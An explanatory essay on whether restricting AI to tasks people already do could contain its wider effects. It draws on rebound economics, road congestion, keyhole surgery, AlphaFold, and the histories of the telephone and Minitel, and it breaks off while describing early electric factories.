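# Limiting AI to existing tasks as a way to contain its wider effects

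## What would it mean to limit AI to tasks people already do?

One way to govern artificial intelligence (AI) is to restrict what people may use it for. A strict version would let AI systems take over work that people already do, such as answering letters or translating contracts, but forbid their use for new activities. The hope is to get existing work done faster or more cheaply while keeping unpredictable effects small.

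The proposal has no standard name and no founding text. Parts of it appear in the economics of automation, in research on how offices adopted computers, and in proposals for tool-like AI such as Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes guaranteed limits on what autonomous systems can act on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with outsiders, describes a similar approach in which the organisation tightly restricts what an agent can do, so that it handles refund disputes or checks claim forms and does little else. Such an agent is easier to control and can do less harm, but it is also far less general.

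A scope cap is any rule, contract term or technical limit that restricts an AI system to a stated set of tasks. The strictest kind is a substitution-only cap, which allows AI to do only tasks that people were doing before it arrived. The owner of the refund agent wants to keep the agent under control, while a substitution-only cap has the more ambitious purpose of containing AI's effects on the rest of society.

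### Three orders of effect

Malone and Rockart (1991), in *Computers, networks, and the corporation*, used transport to explain the effects of a new technology. The first-order effect of trains and cars was that people rode in them instead of using horses and carriages. The second-order effect was that people travelled more, for instance by commuting farther to work. The third-order effect was that people arranged their lives around cheap travel, with suburbs and shopping malls. Malone and Rockart expected computers to change the coordination of work in the same order, first replacing clerks, then leading firms to coordinate more, and eventually making possible kinds of organisation that depend on a great deal of coordination.

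Lucas and Olson (1992) draw the lines differently in *The Impact of Information Technology on Organizational Flexibility*. Their second-order effects fall on the organisation that installs a technology, beyond its original reason for installing it, and their third-order effects fall on the whole industry once many firms have followed. A cap has to separate the replacement from everything that comes after it, so "second-order effects" here covers both of Malone and Rockart's later stages. These effects are either volume effects or new activities. In a volume effect, people do more of the same task because it has become cheaper or easier. A new activity is something that the technology makes possible or worthwhile and that nobody, or none of these particular people, did before.

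### A bank and its letters

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 letters a month, all about lost cards, disputed fees, late payments or changes of address. Forty clerks answer them, taking about 36 minutes a letter. The bank then brings in an AI model under a substitution-only cap, which allows the model to draft replies to those kinds of letter and no others. A clerk checks each draft, which takes nine minutes, so ten clerks can now do the work of forty. The bank could have calculated this replacement in advance.

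Customers who used to wait three weeks now get an answer the next day, and some start to write about small charges they would once have ignored. Letters rise to 16,000 a month, which keeps sixteen clerks busy. The bank has lost a fifth of the saving it expected, which economists call a rebound effect. At 40,000 letters a month, the whole saving would be gone. The cap does not prevent this increase, because every letter is of a permitted kind.

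Then a manager notices that the model could read each customer's past letters together and write, unprompted, to people who seem likely to miss a mortgage payment. The cap forbids this because no clerk ever did it. Some customers might be grateful and others might move their accounts, but the bank has no records it could use to estimate how many would do each.

The bank could dismiss the 24 clerks it no longer needs for letters, or it could have them telephone customers who seem likely to miss a payment. The second choice brings in the activity that the cap kept from the model, because the cap does not apply to clerks working in the time that the model freed. Real banks already face this choice. The technology news outlet DIGIT reported that AI had saved NatWest's retail banking teams more than 70,000 hours by summarising calls and streamlining complaint handling, and that summaries let the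 bank's private banking staff give 30 per cent more time to "customer care". A limit on the summarising software would not determine whether that care is more of the old job or something new.

### Limits of other kinds

Three other limits are easy to confuse with a scope cap. A capability limit restricts what a system can do, whatever its owner permits. For example, the bank could buy a program that sorts letters and fills in templates but can't compose a paragraph about anything else. *Bounded AI might be viable* explores this kind of limit for much stronger systems, which would be very good at some things and comparatively poor at others, so each would be useful only in some domains. A volume cap restricts how much of a task the bank may do with AI, say 10,000 drafts a month, and would have stopped the growth in letters that the scope cap allowed. An access limit restricts who may use the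 system. If only trained clerks can open the model, everyone else is kept out, but the clerks can still ask it for anything.

There is some reason to limit how AI is used rather than what it can do. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, AI has its impact when people turn improved methods into applications and the applications spread through the economy, while the improved methods have little impact on their own. On that view, a scope cap acts at the point where the effects begin. The best-documented narrow system suggests that a capability limit would not be more reliable, even though a system that can do only one thing might seem to need nobody to watch what it is used for.

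### AlphaFold: one ability, many uses

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 is a narrow system that predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Hill and Stein (2026) chose to study it in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* partly because the task it might automate is so clear. Laboratories had already been finding shapes by experiment, which took months or years and often cost $100,000 or more per protein. They had published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s. DeepMind released 365,000 predictions in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

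AlphaFold's predictions hardly replaced experiments, although people had expected them to. Hill and Stein found no decline after the release in the number of experimental structures that scientists deposited in the field's public archive. Biologists instead used the predictions in their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, a researcher works out a molecule's shape from the pattern of X-rays it scatters, and the work goes faster with a similar, known structure as a starting point. That starting point once had to come from an earlier experiment. By early 2024, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the crystal structures that were solved this way, had a reported starting model, and had no close known relative. Hill and Stein allow that habit may partly explain why the predictions didn't replace more experiments, since tenured specialists may prefer to keep doing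 what they are good at.

More changed elsewhere in biology. Hill and Stein found that research on proteins with no experimental structure before 2021 rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to research on proteins that had one, though some of this may be attention that moved from one group to the other. The biochemist Andrea Pauli, for example, had been trying to learn how Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, which led her team to hypothesise that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins together lock on to Bouncer. Further experiments supported this. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that a long decline in laboratory research on novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release. Hill and Stein did not find the same rise in early drug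 research, but many drug firms never publish such work.

Biologists also found uses for AlphaFold that DeepMind had not built it for. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review by DeepMind's own staff, lists several. DeepMind had trained the first version on single proteins, but it could also predict how proteins fit together. One group used it with a second program to screen 8.3 million pairs of yeast proteins and found 1,505 new interactions. Others used it to design proteins that do not occur in nature. Biologists also use its low confidence scores to find regions of a protein that have no fixed shape, since its confidence is often low there. The large number of predicted shapes also made it possible to sort almost all known proteins by shape, as described in *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, although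 laboratories had solved the shapes of less than a tenth of one per cent of them.

*Keep the Future Human* notes that narrow AI has predictable scope and behaviour but can have unpredictable results. AlphaFold's narrowness limits what the program produces, but not what biologists do with the protein shapes it predicts. Unlike a capability limit, a substitution-only cap would have allowed predictions only in place of experiments that some laboratory was going to do. At the average pace of the past fifty years, laboratories would have needed about 77,000 years to work through the 200 million proteins in the database, so the cap would have ruled out nearly all of it.

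The limit might still allow all 200 million predictions. People have been finding the shapes of proteins since the 1950s, so the predictions count as existing work if the task is described as "finding the shapes of proteins".

### What counts as an existing task

This is the baseline problem, and it has at least three parts. One is how finely to describe a task. To score how far AI could replace human work, *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) broke 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities. Someone else could stop at the 923 occupations or go on to a hundred thousand activities, and nothing in the work itself determines which level of detail is right. At the imaginary bank, "dealing with customers" would include the unprompted letters about mortgages, while "replying on paper to a dispute over a fee below £50" would exclude a dispute over £60. Depending on its level of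 detail, a list can permit nearly everything or nearly nothing, so whoever writes it decides how strict the cap is.

The meaning of the limit also depends on whose tasks count. NatWest Group's *being a trusted partner for tomorrows banking through technology* announced an assistant, due in early 2026, that would answer questions from 25,000 customers about their recent spending. Wealthy clients have long been able to ask a private banker, but nobody did this work for most account holders, who would have had to go through their statements themselves. The same question arises in *AlphaFold*, by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), which describes two Turkish undergraduates who taught themselves structural biology from online tutorials and have published 15 papers. Other people already did structural biology, but it was new to these students.

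The limit also depends on the date used to decide which tasks already exist. DIGIT reported that NatWest's assistant Cora went from handling four customer journeys (roughly, kinds of request) to twenty-one in a single year. A list of what AI already did would look very different at the end of that year than at the start. The list of what people do changes too, but more slowly. If a regulator freezes the baseline at 2020, for example, the cap will eventually forbid things that everyone regards as ordinary. If the regulator updates it every year, any new task that AI takes on despite the cap will count as an existing task the following year.

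Translation is clearly an existing task, so it makes a good test. Suppose a town council uses a model to translate all its planning notices into the twelve languages its residents speak. If tasks are classified by kind, the model is doing more of the same work, which is a volume effect. But no one would have paid a translator for a notice about a bus shelter, so at the level of individual documents, the model is doing work that would never have been done. And a resident who can now read the notices might object to a building plan for the first time, which is a new activity for that resident.

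A cap could allow AI to produce a document only if someone would have paid for it before. This test comes closest to the purpose of the proposal, but it would be hard to apply, because an inspector would have to work out what people would have decided about every notice when no one ever made that decision. It would also prohibit all the extra work that people want only because the price has fallen. An inspector could more easily check tasks against a list of permitted kinds, fixed at a given date. Such a list would allow the bus-shelter notices, along with whatever residents go on to do with them. Any workable cap will probably be a list of this sort, and so will not limit the volume of work within each kind of task.

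### The case for a cap

The argument for a substitution-only cap rests on three premises:

1. The effects that are hardest to foresee come from new activities.
2. Existing tasks already have rules, training and liability that fit them.
3. Someone can draw the boundary between existing tasks and new activities, and hold it.

If all three claims are true, a cap removes the worst of the uncertainty and limits AI to work where institutions are ready for it. The third claim matters more than the first, because there can be no cap without it. If the first is only partly true, a cap still contains some of AI's effects.

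The bank's experience supports the first premise. It could calculate the replacement from its own records, but it had no records about unprompted letters. But enough of an old activity can also change its surroundings in ways that nobody planned. Suburbs grew out of journeys home from work, which people had always made, and a rule that limited cars to the purposes of carriages would have let every commuter through. Lucas and Olson describe a commercial case. American Airlines introduced a computerised reservations system in 1961 to cope with rising passenger numbers and improve its service. Booking seats was already a well-established task. Other airlines followed, and the need for such a system made it much more expensive to start an airline. From their reading of the history, Lucas and Olson think it highly unlikely that anyone had planned this. The barrier grew after 1976, when American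 and United began to market their systems to travel agents, a new line of business that a cap might have stopped. But by Lucas and Olson's account, the barrier was already forming when the systems handled only the airlines' own bookings.

British banking illustrates the second premise. *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, from Which?, explains that customers normally complain to the bank first and can then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free and independent body that can order compensation. This process covers even small mistakes. In one case, the ombudsman considered what NatWest owed a customer after an employee wrongly told him that a warning about a £100 excess had appeared when he made a transaction. The bank had already paid some compensation, and the ombudsman did not think a human error made it fair to require the bank to refund the excess as well.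 If a model had drafted the same false statement, there would at least have been a complaints procedure and an ombudsman to deal with it.

Such rules assume that tasks are done at the pace people work. An employee who misremembers a policy misleads one customer at a time, while a model with the same fault can mislead everyone who asks that week. Organisations could let people complain for free partly because writing a complaint took an evening. The Financial Ombudsman Service, in *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, welcomes clear submissions that people prepare with AI, but also reports needlessly long ones that cite laws and past decisions that don't exist. The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow repeats the service's example of professional representatives who answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got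 a free lawyer'* reports that other British public bodies are struggling with AI-written complaints too. A substitution-only cap would permit all of this because complaining is an existing task.

The baseline problem is a reason to doubt the third premise, that someone can draw the line cleanly. Drawing it also takes more than a list of permitted tasks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks those who set a system's scope to work out its intended use, unintended uses and foreseeable misuses. The bank would have to decide, for instance, what the model should do with a letter in which a customer disputes a fee and then asks whether to take out a loan.

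Keeping AI within that limit is a separate difficulty. Researchers use the term "function creep" for the gradual spread of a system beyond the purposes for which people accepted it. Cora's growth from four kinds of request to twenty-one shows how fast a firm can widen a system's scope once it is running, although, as far as the reports go, NatWest had not promised to stop at four. The imaginary bank could widen the scope even more easily with a general-purpose model, which people can direct in ordinary language to attempt almost any task without retraining. A bank with a letter-sorting machine would have had to buy a second machine to write to customers about their mortgages, whereas a bank with a general-purpose model only needs someone to edit the instructions.

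## If AI only replaces existing work, does the amount of that work stay the same?

Even if nobody ever edits the instructions for the bank's model to add another kind of letter, the number of letters can still grow, as it did when replies began arriving the next day. Economists have argued about this kind of increase since the nineteenth century, mostly about fuel use, and they have ways to measure it.

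William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that using coal more efficiently would make Britain's supply run out sooner. Efficiency would help industry expand, and a larger industry would burn more coal. In a passage quoted by Monthly Review, he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it. John Maynard Keynes later called Jevons's argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). Economists still speak of a Jevons paradox, or backfire, when an efficiency gain raises total use, but most now treat it as the extreme case of a more common effect.

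### How economists measure rebound

The ordinary case is a partial rebound, like the bank's loss of a fifth of its expected saving. In general:

$$\text{rebound} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}$$

The expected saving is what an engineer would calculate by assuming that nobody changes their behaviour. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10 kilowatt-hours. If the owner runs the new one a little more and uses 1 of those 10, the rebound is 10 per cent.

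Economists divide rebound by where the extra use occurs. Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that became cheaper, such as more driving in a car that needs less fuel. Indirect rebound comes from spending the savings on something else, such as a flight, which burns a lot of fuel, or books, which take very little. Economy-wide rebound works through markets. If American cars need less oil, the world price of oil falls and people in other countries buy more. Cheaper energy may also make the whole economy grow, as Jevons argued.

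The bank's model can have both direct and indirect effects without drafting any new kind of letter. The direct effect is the extra letters, and an indirect effect is that the clerks it frees up call customers about their mortgages. If every bank did the same, clerks might become easier to hire, and firms that could never afford a complaints department might open one.

### An 80 per cent fall in cost

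The size of the direct effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people want for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose people do a task 1,000 times a year at £10 each time, and AI cuts the cost to £2. If they still did it 1,000 times a year, annual spending would fall from £10,000 to £2,000. With a constant elasticity *e*, the quantity is instead multiplied by 5 to the power *e*, because the task now costs a fifth as much.

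| Price elasticity | Times a year | Total spending | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1,101 | £2,203 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2,236 | £4,472 | 31% |
| 1 | 5,000 | £10,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 11,180 | £22,361 | 255% |

Gillingham and colleagues equate an elasticity of 0.5 with a rebound of 50 per cent, but their rule is for small improvements. After a one per cent fall in cost, each extra task costs almost as much as the old ones did, so extra tasks use up the saving quickly. After an 80 per cent fall, the 1,236 extra tasks cost only £2 each and use up £2,472 of the £8,000 saving, or 31 per cent. So at this elasticity, when cost falls further, extra tasks use up a smaller share of the saving, but activity increases much more.

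For second-order effects, the increase in activity matters more than the lost saving. At an elasticity of 0.5, spending falls by more than half, which would please a finance director. But if the task is writing complaints, whoever has to read them now receives 2,236 a year instead of 1,000. Rebound research began with fuel, where the aim was to use less. A rebound of 31 per cent is a fairly good result by that standard, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to leave the rest of the world as it was.

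The table uses the same elasticity at every price from £10 to £2. Real demand may stop growing before the price reaches £2, or jump once a new group of people can afford the task. Time and trouble also affect demand. The bank's customers never paid for a reply, but they used to wait three weeks for one.

### Energy use usually rebounds only in part

Modern evidence on energy largely contradicts Jevons's prediction. Gillingham and colleagues selected the studies that best isolated the effect of price on driving and electricity use. Most of these put the direct rebound between 5 and 25 per cent. The usual range is 20 to 40 per cent when it includes what consumers do with the money they save. Their guess, which they call subjective, is that the total rarely exceeds 60 per cent even with economy-wide effects. They found no convincing evidence of backfire, though they say very little is known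 about whether efficiency leads to further inventions that use energy.

These percentages can't be applied directly to AI. They describe short and medium periods, and people make their largest adjustments slowly, for instance when they choose where to live. They also vary with time and place. One study in the review estimated that Americans' short-run elasticity of demand for petrol fell from between 0.21 and 0.34 in the late 1970s to between 0.03 and 0.08 in the early 2000s.

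A new machine also usually differs from the old one in more than price. The review describes a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances with efficient ones. Electricity use fell by only 7 per cent when they replaced a refrigerator, and it rose when they replaced an air conditioner. The new refrigerators may have been much larger and the new air conditioners quieter, and the households had also received a subsidy. AI tends to bring such changes too. A model that drafts letters is cheaper than a clerk, but it also works at night and in other languages, and people may respond to that more than to the price.

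### Roads fill up again

Road traffic responds much more strongly. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) examines how traffic in 228 American metropolitan areas responded to new interstate highways between 1983 and 2003. Because planners may build roads where they expect traffic, Duranton and Turner predicted how much highway each area would have from a 1947 plan of the interstate network, an 1898 railway map, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Many highways follow these old routes, but nobody chose the routes with 1990s traffic in mind.

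Duranton and Turner found that 10 per cent more interstate lanes led to 10.3 per cent more driving on the interstates. Their simpler methods, which didn't use the old maps, gave 8.6 and 10 per cent. A wider road makes journeys faster, so people drive more until the road is about as slow as it was before. They also found no evidence that public transport reduces traffic, presumably because other drivers take the road space that bus passengers leave.

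They also estimated where the new traffic came from. Lorries and other commercial vehicles accounted for 19 to 29 per cent of it, extra driving by households for 9 to 39 per cent, and people who moved to the area for 5 to 21 per cent. At most 10 per cent came from other roads. Limiting the roads to existing uses would have stopped none of these journeys, including those of families who had moved to the city partly because of its roads.

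The wait at the bank used to discourage people from writing about small charges, much as traffic jams discourage short trips. The model removed that wait. This suggests that demand may grow most for free services that people have to wait for. The road figures measure the response to extra lanes, though, so they can't be read as price elasticities.

### Gallbladder surgery

The closest case comes from surgery where, unlike with fuel or roads, one way of doing a job replaced another. Around 1990, surgeons began to remove gallbladders through a few small cuts, guided by a camera, instead of through a single long cut. They were removing the same organ for the same disease, so a substitution-only cap would have permitted the change.

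*Increased cholecystectomy rate after the introduction of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Legorreta, Silber and colleagues, 1993) examined claims from a large American health maintenance organisation, a type of health plan that provides care for a fixed payment per member. Between 1988 and 1992, the cost of each gallbladder removal fell by 25.1 per cent, but the number of operations rose from 1.35 to 2.15 per thousand members, and total spending on gallbladder disease rose by 11.4 per cent. These figures imply that spending on the operations alone rose by about 19 per cent, a rebound of nearly 180 per cent. A rebound above 100 per cent is called backfire, which Gillingham and colleagues could not find in energy.

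A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, so Legorreta and colleagues also checked two other operations in the same plan. Surgeons removed appendixes at almost the same rate in 1992 as in 1988, as one would expect of an emergency operation. Hernia repair is more like gallbladder surgery, because patients and doctors have some choice about it, and its rate did not change significantly either. The increase was therefore specific to gallbladder surgery. Legorreta and colleagues suspected that doctors had started to operate on patients they would previously have left alone. The lower price probably mattered less to those patients than the smaller wound and quicker recovery. The extra operations were not necessarily wasted, since gallstones that are only a nuisance one year can cause an emergency the next.

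The same technique did not have this effect everywhere. *Growing use of laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Chen, Daley and colleagues, 1998) followed 43 hospitals of the Veterans Administration, the US public health system for veterans, from October 1991 to December 1993. Surgeons there steadily adopted the new method, but the total number of gallbladder operations stayed level and the patients were about as ill as before. These figures would miss any jump before October 1991. Chen and colleagues contrast them with the growth others had reported in private medicine, and suggest that differences in patients, organisation and financing may explain the contrast.

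A tight budget may not be enough to prevent growth. Health maintenance organisations also have a strong reason to hold costs down, yet *Managed Care and Medical Technology* (Chernew, Fendrick and Hirth, 1997) found no systematic difference between them and the general population in how fast the use of keyhole gallbladder surgery grew. The veterans' hospitals show that substitution without growth is possible, but not which feature of those hospitals was responsible, so they give little guidance to anyone who wants to copy the result.

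### What researchers know about rebound from AI

There is much less evidence about AI, and most of it concerns energy. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies, 523 of them on the environment. Only 11 per cent of the environmental studies dealt with systemic effects, which include rebound. The choice of subject seems to affect the conclusion, as 92 per cent of the studies of particular applications were favourable to AI, compared with 53 per cent of those of systemic effects. The main searches ended in December 2024, so the review will have missed much recent work.

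*The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites an estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) reports that Google's emissions were 51 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2019 despite gains in efficiency. Citing Luccioni and colleagues (2025), it warns that demand for computing could outpace efficiency gains.

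Making work more efficient may well increase the amount of it, but a rising total doesn't show how much of the increase efficiency caused. People would have used more computing in 2024 than in 2019 even if chips had not improved, and nobody knows how much more. Gillingham and colleagues make the same point about energy. Efficiency and consumption both rose for a century, but to prove that the first caused the second, a researcher would need to know how much energy people would have used if efficiency had not improved.

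*AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to make up for the lack of data. It estimates how the energy used by American offices, factories and freight would change if AI took over or assisted with all the tasks it could, leaving out the electricity that AI itself uses. Its equation has one term for changes in existing services and another for new ones. If AI cuts the energy needed per unit of output by a share *η*, activity has to grow by *η*/(1 − *η*) to cancel the saving. For an 80 per cent cut, activity has to grow by 400 per cent, the same fivefold rise as in the table above. The paper assumes much smaller cuts, so in its model growth of 18 to 27 per cent is enough.

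In their main result, He and colleagues set the term for new services to zero because they expect such services to take decades to develop. In effect, they simulated a substitution-only cap that works perfectly. Energy use still rose, with a middle estimate of 2.16 quadrillion British thermal units a year, which is about 6 per cent of what these sectors use and more than three times what American data centres consumed in 2023. Nine in ten runs gave an increase of between 0.52 and 4.12 quadrillion. Industry and transport accounted for the whole increase, while commercial buildings saved a little because an office needs only a limited amount of heating and light.

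The result depends heavily on what He and colleagues assumed about demand. They gave each sector a multiplier for how strongly demand responds to lower costs, with a break-even point of about 0.8. They used values from 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and from 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport, so the ranges largely determined whether energy use rose or fell in each sector. They took these ranges from research on older technologies, including taxi apps, because no estimates of rebound from AI exist yet for these sectors. The simulation is therefore good evidence that existing work alone could raise energy use, but only weak evidence that this will happen.

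The amount of existing work may grow when AI takes it over. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI built to make quick decisions inside other software, such as whether a document meets a standard. The company named it after Jevons, in the hope that cheap decisions would find many more uses. Hill suggests that a firm which now checks a tenth of its transactions might check all of them, or that it might judge a proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. Checking everything employees do would change their working lives, even though each check is an existing kind of task. Ten times as many checks would not provide ten times as much knowledge, however. Hill cites a test in which nine AI judges together provided about as much information as two independent ones. He presents all this as something to be tested.

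### When the amount of work hardly changes

Rebound is small when people already have as much of something as they want. Gillingham and colleagues describe an experiment that gave households more efficient washing machines. The elasticity was 0.06, the lowest in the table above, so even an 80 per cent fall in cost would add only a tenth to the amount of washing. Appendix operations are similar, since people don't have one just because it has become more convenient. In an office, making payroll corrections easier may add little to the number of them, but making market research easier would probably lead to more requests for it.

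Outside rules may also fix the quantity. If the law requires each company to file one set of accounts a year, companies will not file a second set just because accounting becomes cheaper. They could still write longer accounts or more drafts.

A third possibility is that AI speeds up only one step. If drafting is a quarter of the cost of a finished letter, an 80 per cent fall in the cost of drafting lowers the total by 20 per cent. At an elasticity of 1, the number of letters then grows by a quarter instead of fivefold. Hill makes a similar point about machine checks, since people have to set them up and review the doubtful cases. This protection is less dependable than the other two, because firms will try to automate a slow and expensive step next. At the imaginary bank, the clerks' nine minutes of checking keep the number of replies down, but a manager who trusted the model more could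 cut the checking to two minutes.

### Adding a limit on volume

A regulator who wants to keep second-order effects small therefore can't rely on a list of permitted tasks unless one of these brakes is firmly in place. The obvious remedy is to add a volume cap, such as the limit of 10,000 drafts a month at the bank.

Gillingham and colleagues would object that this throws away the benefit. People drive more or cool their homes more because they value it, so they see rebound as usually a gain and think policies to suppress it are likely to do more harm than good. They make an exception where the extra use severely harms other people. That seems the right test for AI too. It counts against limiting how many planning notices a town council may translate, since residents gain from each one and nobody else loses much. A limit is easier to justify for complaints that firms file by the thousand,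 because the ombudsman has to read them while other people's cases wait.

Volume is also hard to define. In the washing machine experiment, households washed more clothes by putting more into each load, so a limit on the number of loads would not have prevented the increase. Similarly, a bank that limited the number of drafts could still have the model answer five questions in one long letter.

Even a well-designed volume cap shifts some of AI's effects elsewhere. If 16,000 letters arrived and only 10,000 AI drafts were allowed, the bank would need twenty-four clerks to answer the other 6,000 by hand. It would more likely let those letters wait, and as the queue grew, customers would stop writing about small charges. Once letters had fallen back to 10,000, the bank would need only ten clerks in all, compared with sixteen without the volume cap, so the volume cap would have released six more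 people for work that neither cap covers.

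## Do people keep a new technology to the job it was introduced for?

Researchers who study how technologies spread have found that people often change an invention, or find other uses for it, when nobody formally stops them. If a bank buys a model to draft letters and sets no formal cap, its clerks may therefore start using it for other things, even though they still have letters to answer.

*Re-invention in the innovation process* (Rice and Rogers, 1980) uses "reinvention", the usual term, for the changes people make to an innovation after someone else has invented it. Its example is Dial-A-Ride, a flexible service of small buses that feeds passengers into regular bus routes, and it classifies changes by whether they were deliberate and where they came from. Rice and Rogers noted that there were already more than 3,000 publications on how innovations spread, beginning with a 1943 study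 of farmers who adopted hybrid corn. A farmer can do little with hybrid seed except plant it, but a town that copies another town's bus service can change the routes, the hours and the passengers it serves.

Everett Rogers argued more generally in his textbook *Diffusion of Innovations* that people are more likely to reinvent a tool if it has many possible uses, or if its parts are loosely connected, so that changing one doesn't disturb the others. A general-purpose AI model fits both descriptions, since new instructions are enough to give it a new job.

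Reinvention, though, includes changes that a substitution-only cap would allow, such as a town moving a bus stop. The histories of the telephone and the French Minitel network show more clearly how far people can move from a technology's original job.

### The telephone

American telephone companies at first treated the telephone as a better telegraph. According to the University of Houston's summary of research by the sociologist Claude Fischer, their advertisements recommended it for passing on news, ordering groceries and sending urgent messages. The companies expected calls to be brief, as telegrams had to be. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer described notices in telephone directories that told customers to keep their calls practical and quick.

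Customers chatted on the telephone anyway. Smithsonian Magazine reports that a telephone company manager surveyed calls in 1909 and classed 30 per cent as "idle gossip", averaging 7.5 minutes each. If the other calls averaged three minutes, gossip took up more than half of all call time. The manager disliked this, and he had a commercial reason to, because a long chat tied up a line without earning the company anything extra where customers paid a flat rate for local calls.

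The companies changed their minds in the 1920s, when they saw they could make money from sociable calls. The Bell company began to tell long-distance customers "Your voice is you!" Fischer (1990) credits customers alone with turning the telephone into a sociable instrument, despite the industry's resistance.

Advertisements are better evidence of what companies wanted than of what customers did, and one manager's idea of gossip is a rough measure. But the companies are unlikely to have complained about chatting for years if few people had done it. Their limit was weak because they relied mostly on advice and disapproval, so this case shows how little a stated purpose achieves by itself, but not what a firm rule might have done.

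People had always chatted in person, so chatting by telephone was new only by comparison with the telegraph. A substitution-only cap on the telephone would have allowed chatting if the baseline was everything people already talked about, but not if it was only what they put in telegrams.

### Minitel

In 1977 Gérard Théry, the head of France's telephone administration, wanted an answer to British videotex, a system for reading pages of information from a distant computer over a telephone line. According to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020), his staff proposed both a trial of various services in a town near Versailles and an electronic directory to replace the printed telephone book.

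The directory gave households a reason to accept the Minitel, a terminal with a small screen and a keyboard. Hart (1988), in *The Teletel/Minitel System in France*, reports that the administration lent out the simplest model for free and announced that it would stop printing directories. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Information to Communication*, calls the directory an excuse and says the administration mainly wanted terminals in millions of homes so that a market in other services would develop. But the planners had in mind services that offered information or sold things, and early official documents hardly mention messages between users.

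At first the directory was the most used service, at about 20 minutes per terminal per month. Although it was a straightforward replacement for printed directories, people found new uses for it. Hart describes some who searched the whole country for long-lost friends and others who compiled cheap mailing lists for newsletters and advertisements. Printed directories had the same names and addresses, but few people would have read through every volume to find one friend.

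Messaging was the larger surprise. The trial in Vélizy, near Versailles, included a channel for sending comments to the project team, and users soon turned it into a place for general discussion. In 1982 hackers did something similar to the technical support facility of an information service called Grétel. Feenberg writes that its operators resisted feebly, perhaps only for show, then adopted the idea and made a fortune. Other firms followed, and some became famous for "pink" messaging, in which people flirted under pseudonyms.

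The share of traffic this made up is uncertain. Feenberg cites a figure of 40 per cent of domestic traffic hours in 1987, although only a minority of users took part. Hart attributes roughly 40 per cent of traffic to banking and financial data and another 20 per cent to news. Most of his data came from a presentation at a terminal manufacturer's sales meeting in July 1985, so his figures probably describe an earlier period than Feenberg's, and they may include more business use.

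Both, however, describe how the national data network that carried Minitel traffic failed under the load in the summer of 1985. Feenberg blames hundreds of thousands of people skipping from one messaging service to another. Hart says people came home from work, called the leisure services at the same time, and kept redialling when they couldn't get through. Banks and government agencies lost their connections too, so a use that barely appeared in the plans had disrupted organisations that had nothing to do with it. The following year, students coordinated a national strike through the messaging service of the newspaper *Libération*.

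Minitel's planners had not tried to limit it to a narrow set of uses. After 1981 the government restricted the telephone administration to the directory so that the state would not interfere with online content, but it let anyone with a publisher's licence offer other services. The restriction therefore did little to limit what the network was used for. The administration also had little reason to object to pink messaging. IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel* describes these services as the most lucrative on the network, and the state took about a third of what service providers earned.

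Britain's Prestel was more tightly controlled, with all its content kept on central computers, and it attracted only 76,000 subscribers in its first five years. IEEE Spectrum argues that this kind of centralisation held back new services by shutting out small firms. Prestel's customers also had to buy an expensive decoder for their televisions, so central control can't explain the whole difference. But Prestel is not an encouraging example of containment, because a network that few people join will have few wider effects of any kind.

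### Factories that kept their shafts

Telephone and Minitel users mostly wanted company. A business is more likely to go beyond a technology's original job because it can make more money by doing so, as American manufacturers discovered when they replaced steam power with electricity.

Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires* how one large engine drove the machines in a steam-powered factory. The engine turned iron shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

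The owners of the earliest electric factories replaced the steam engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts where they were. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

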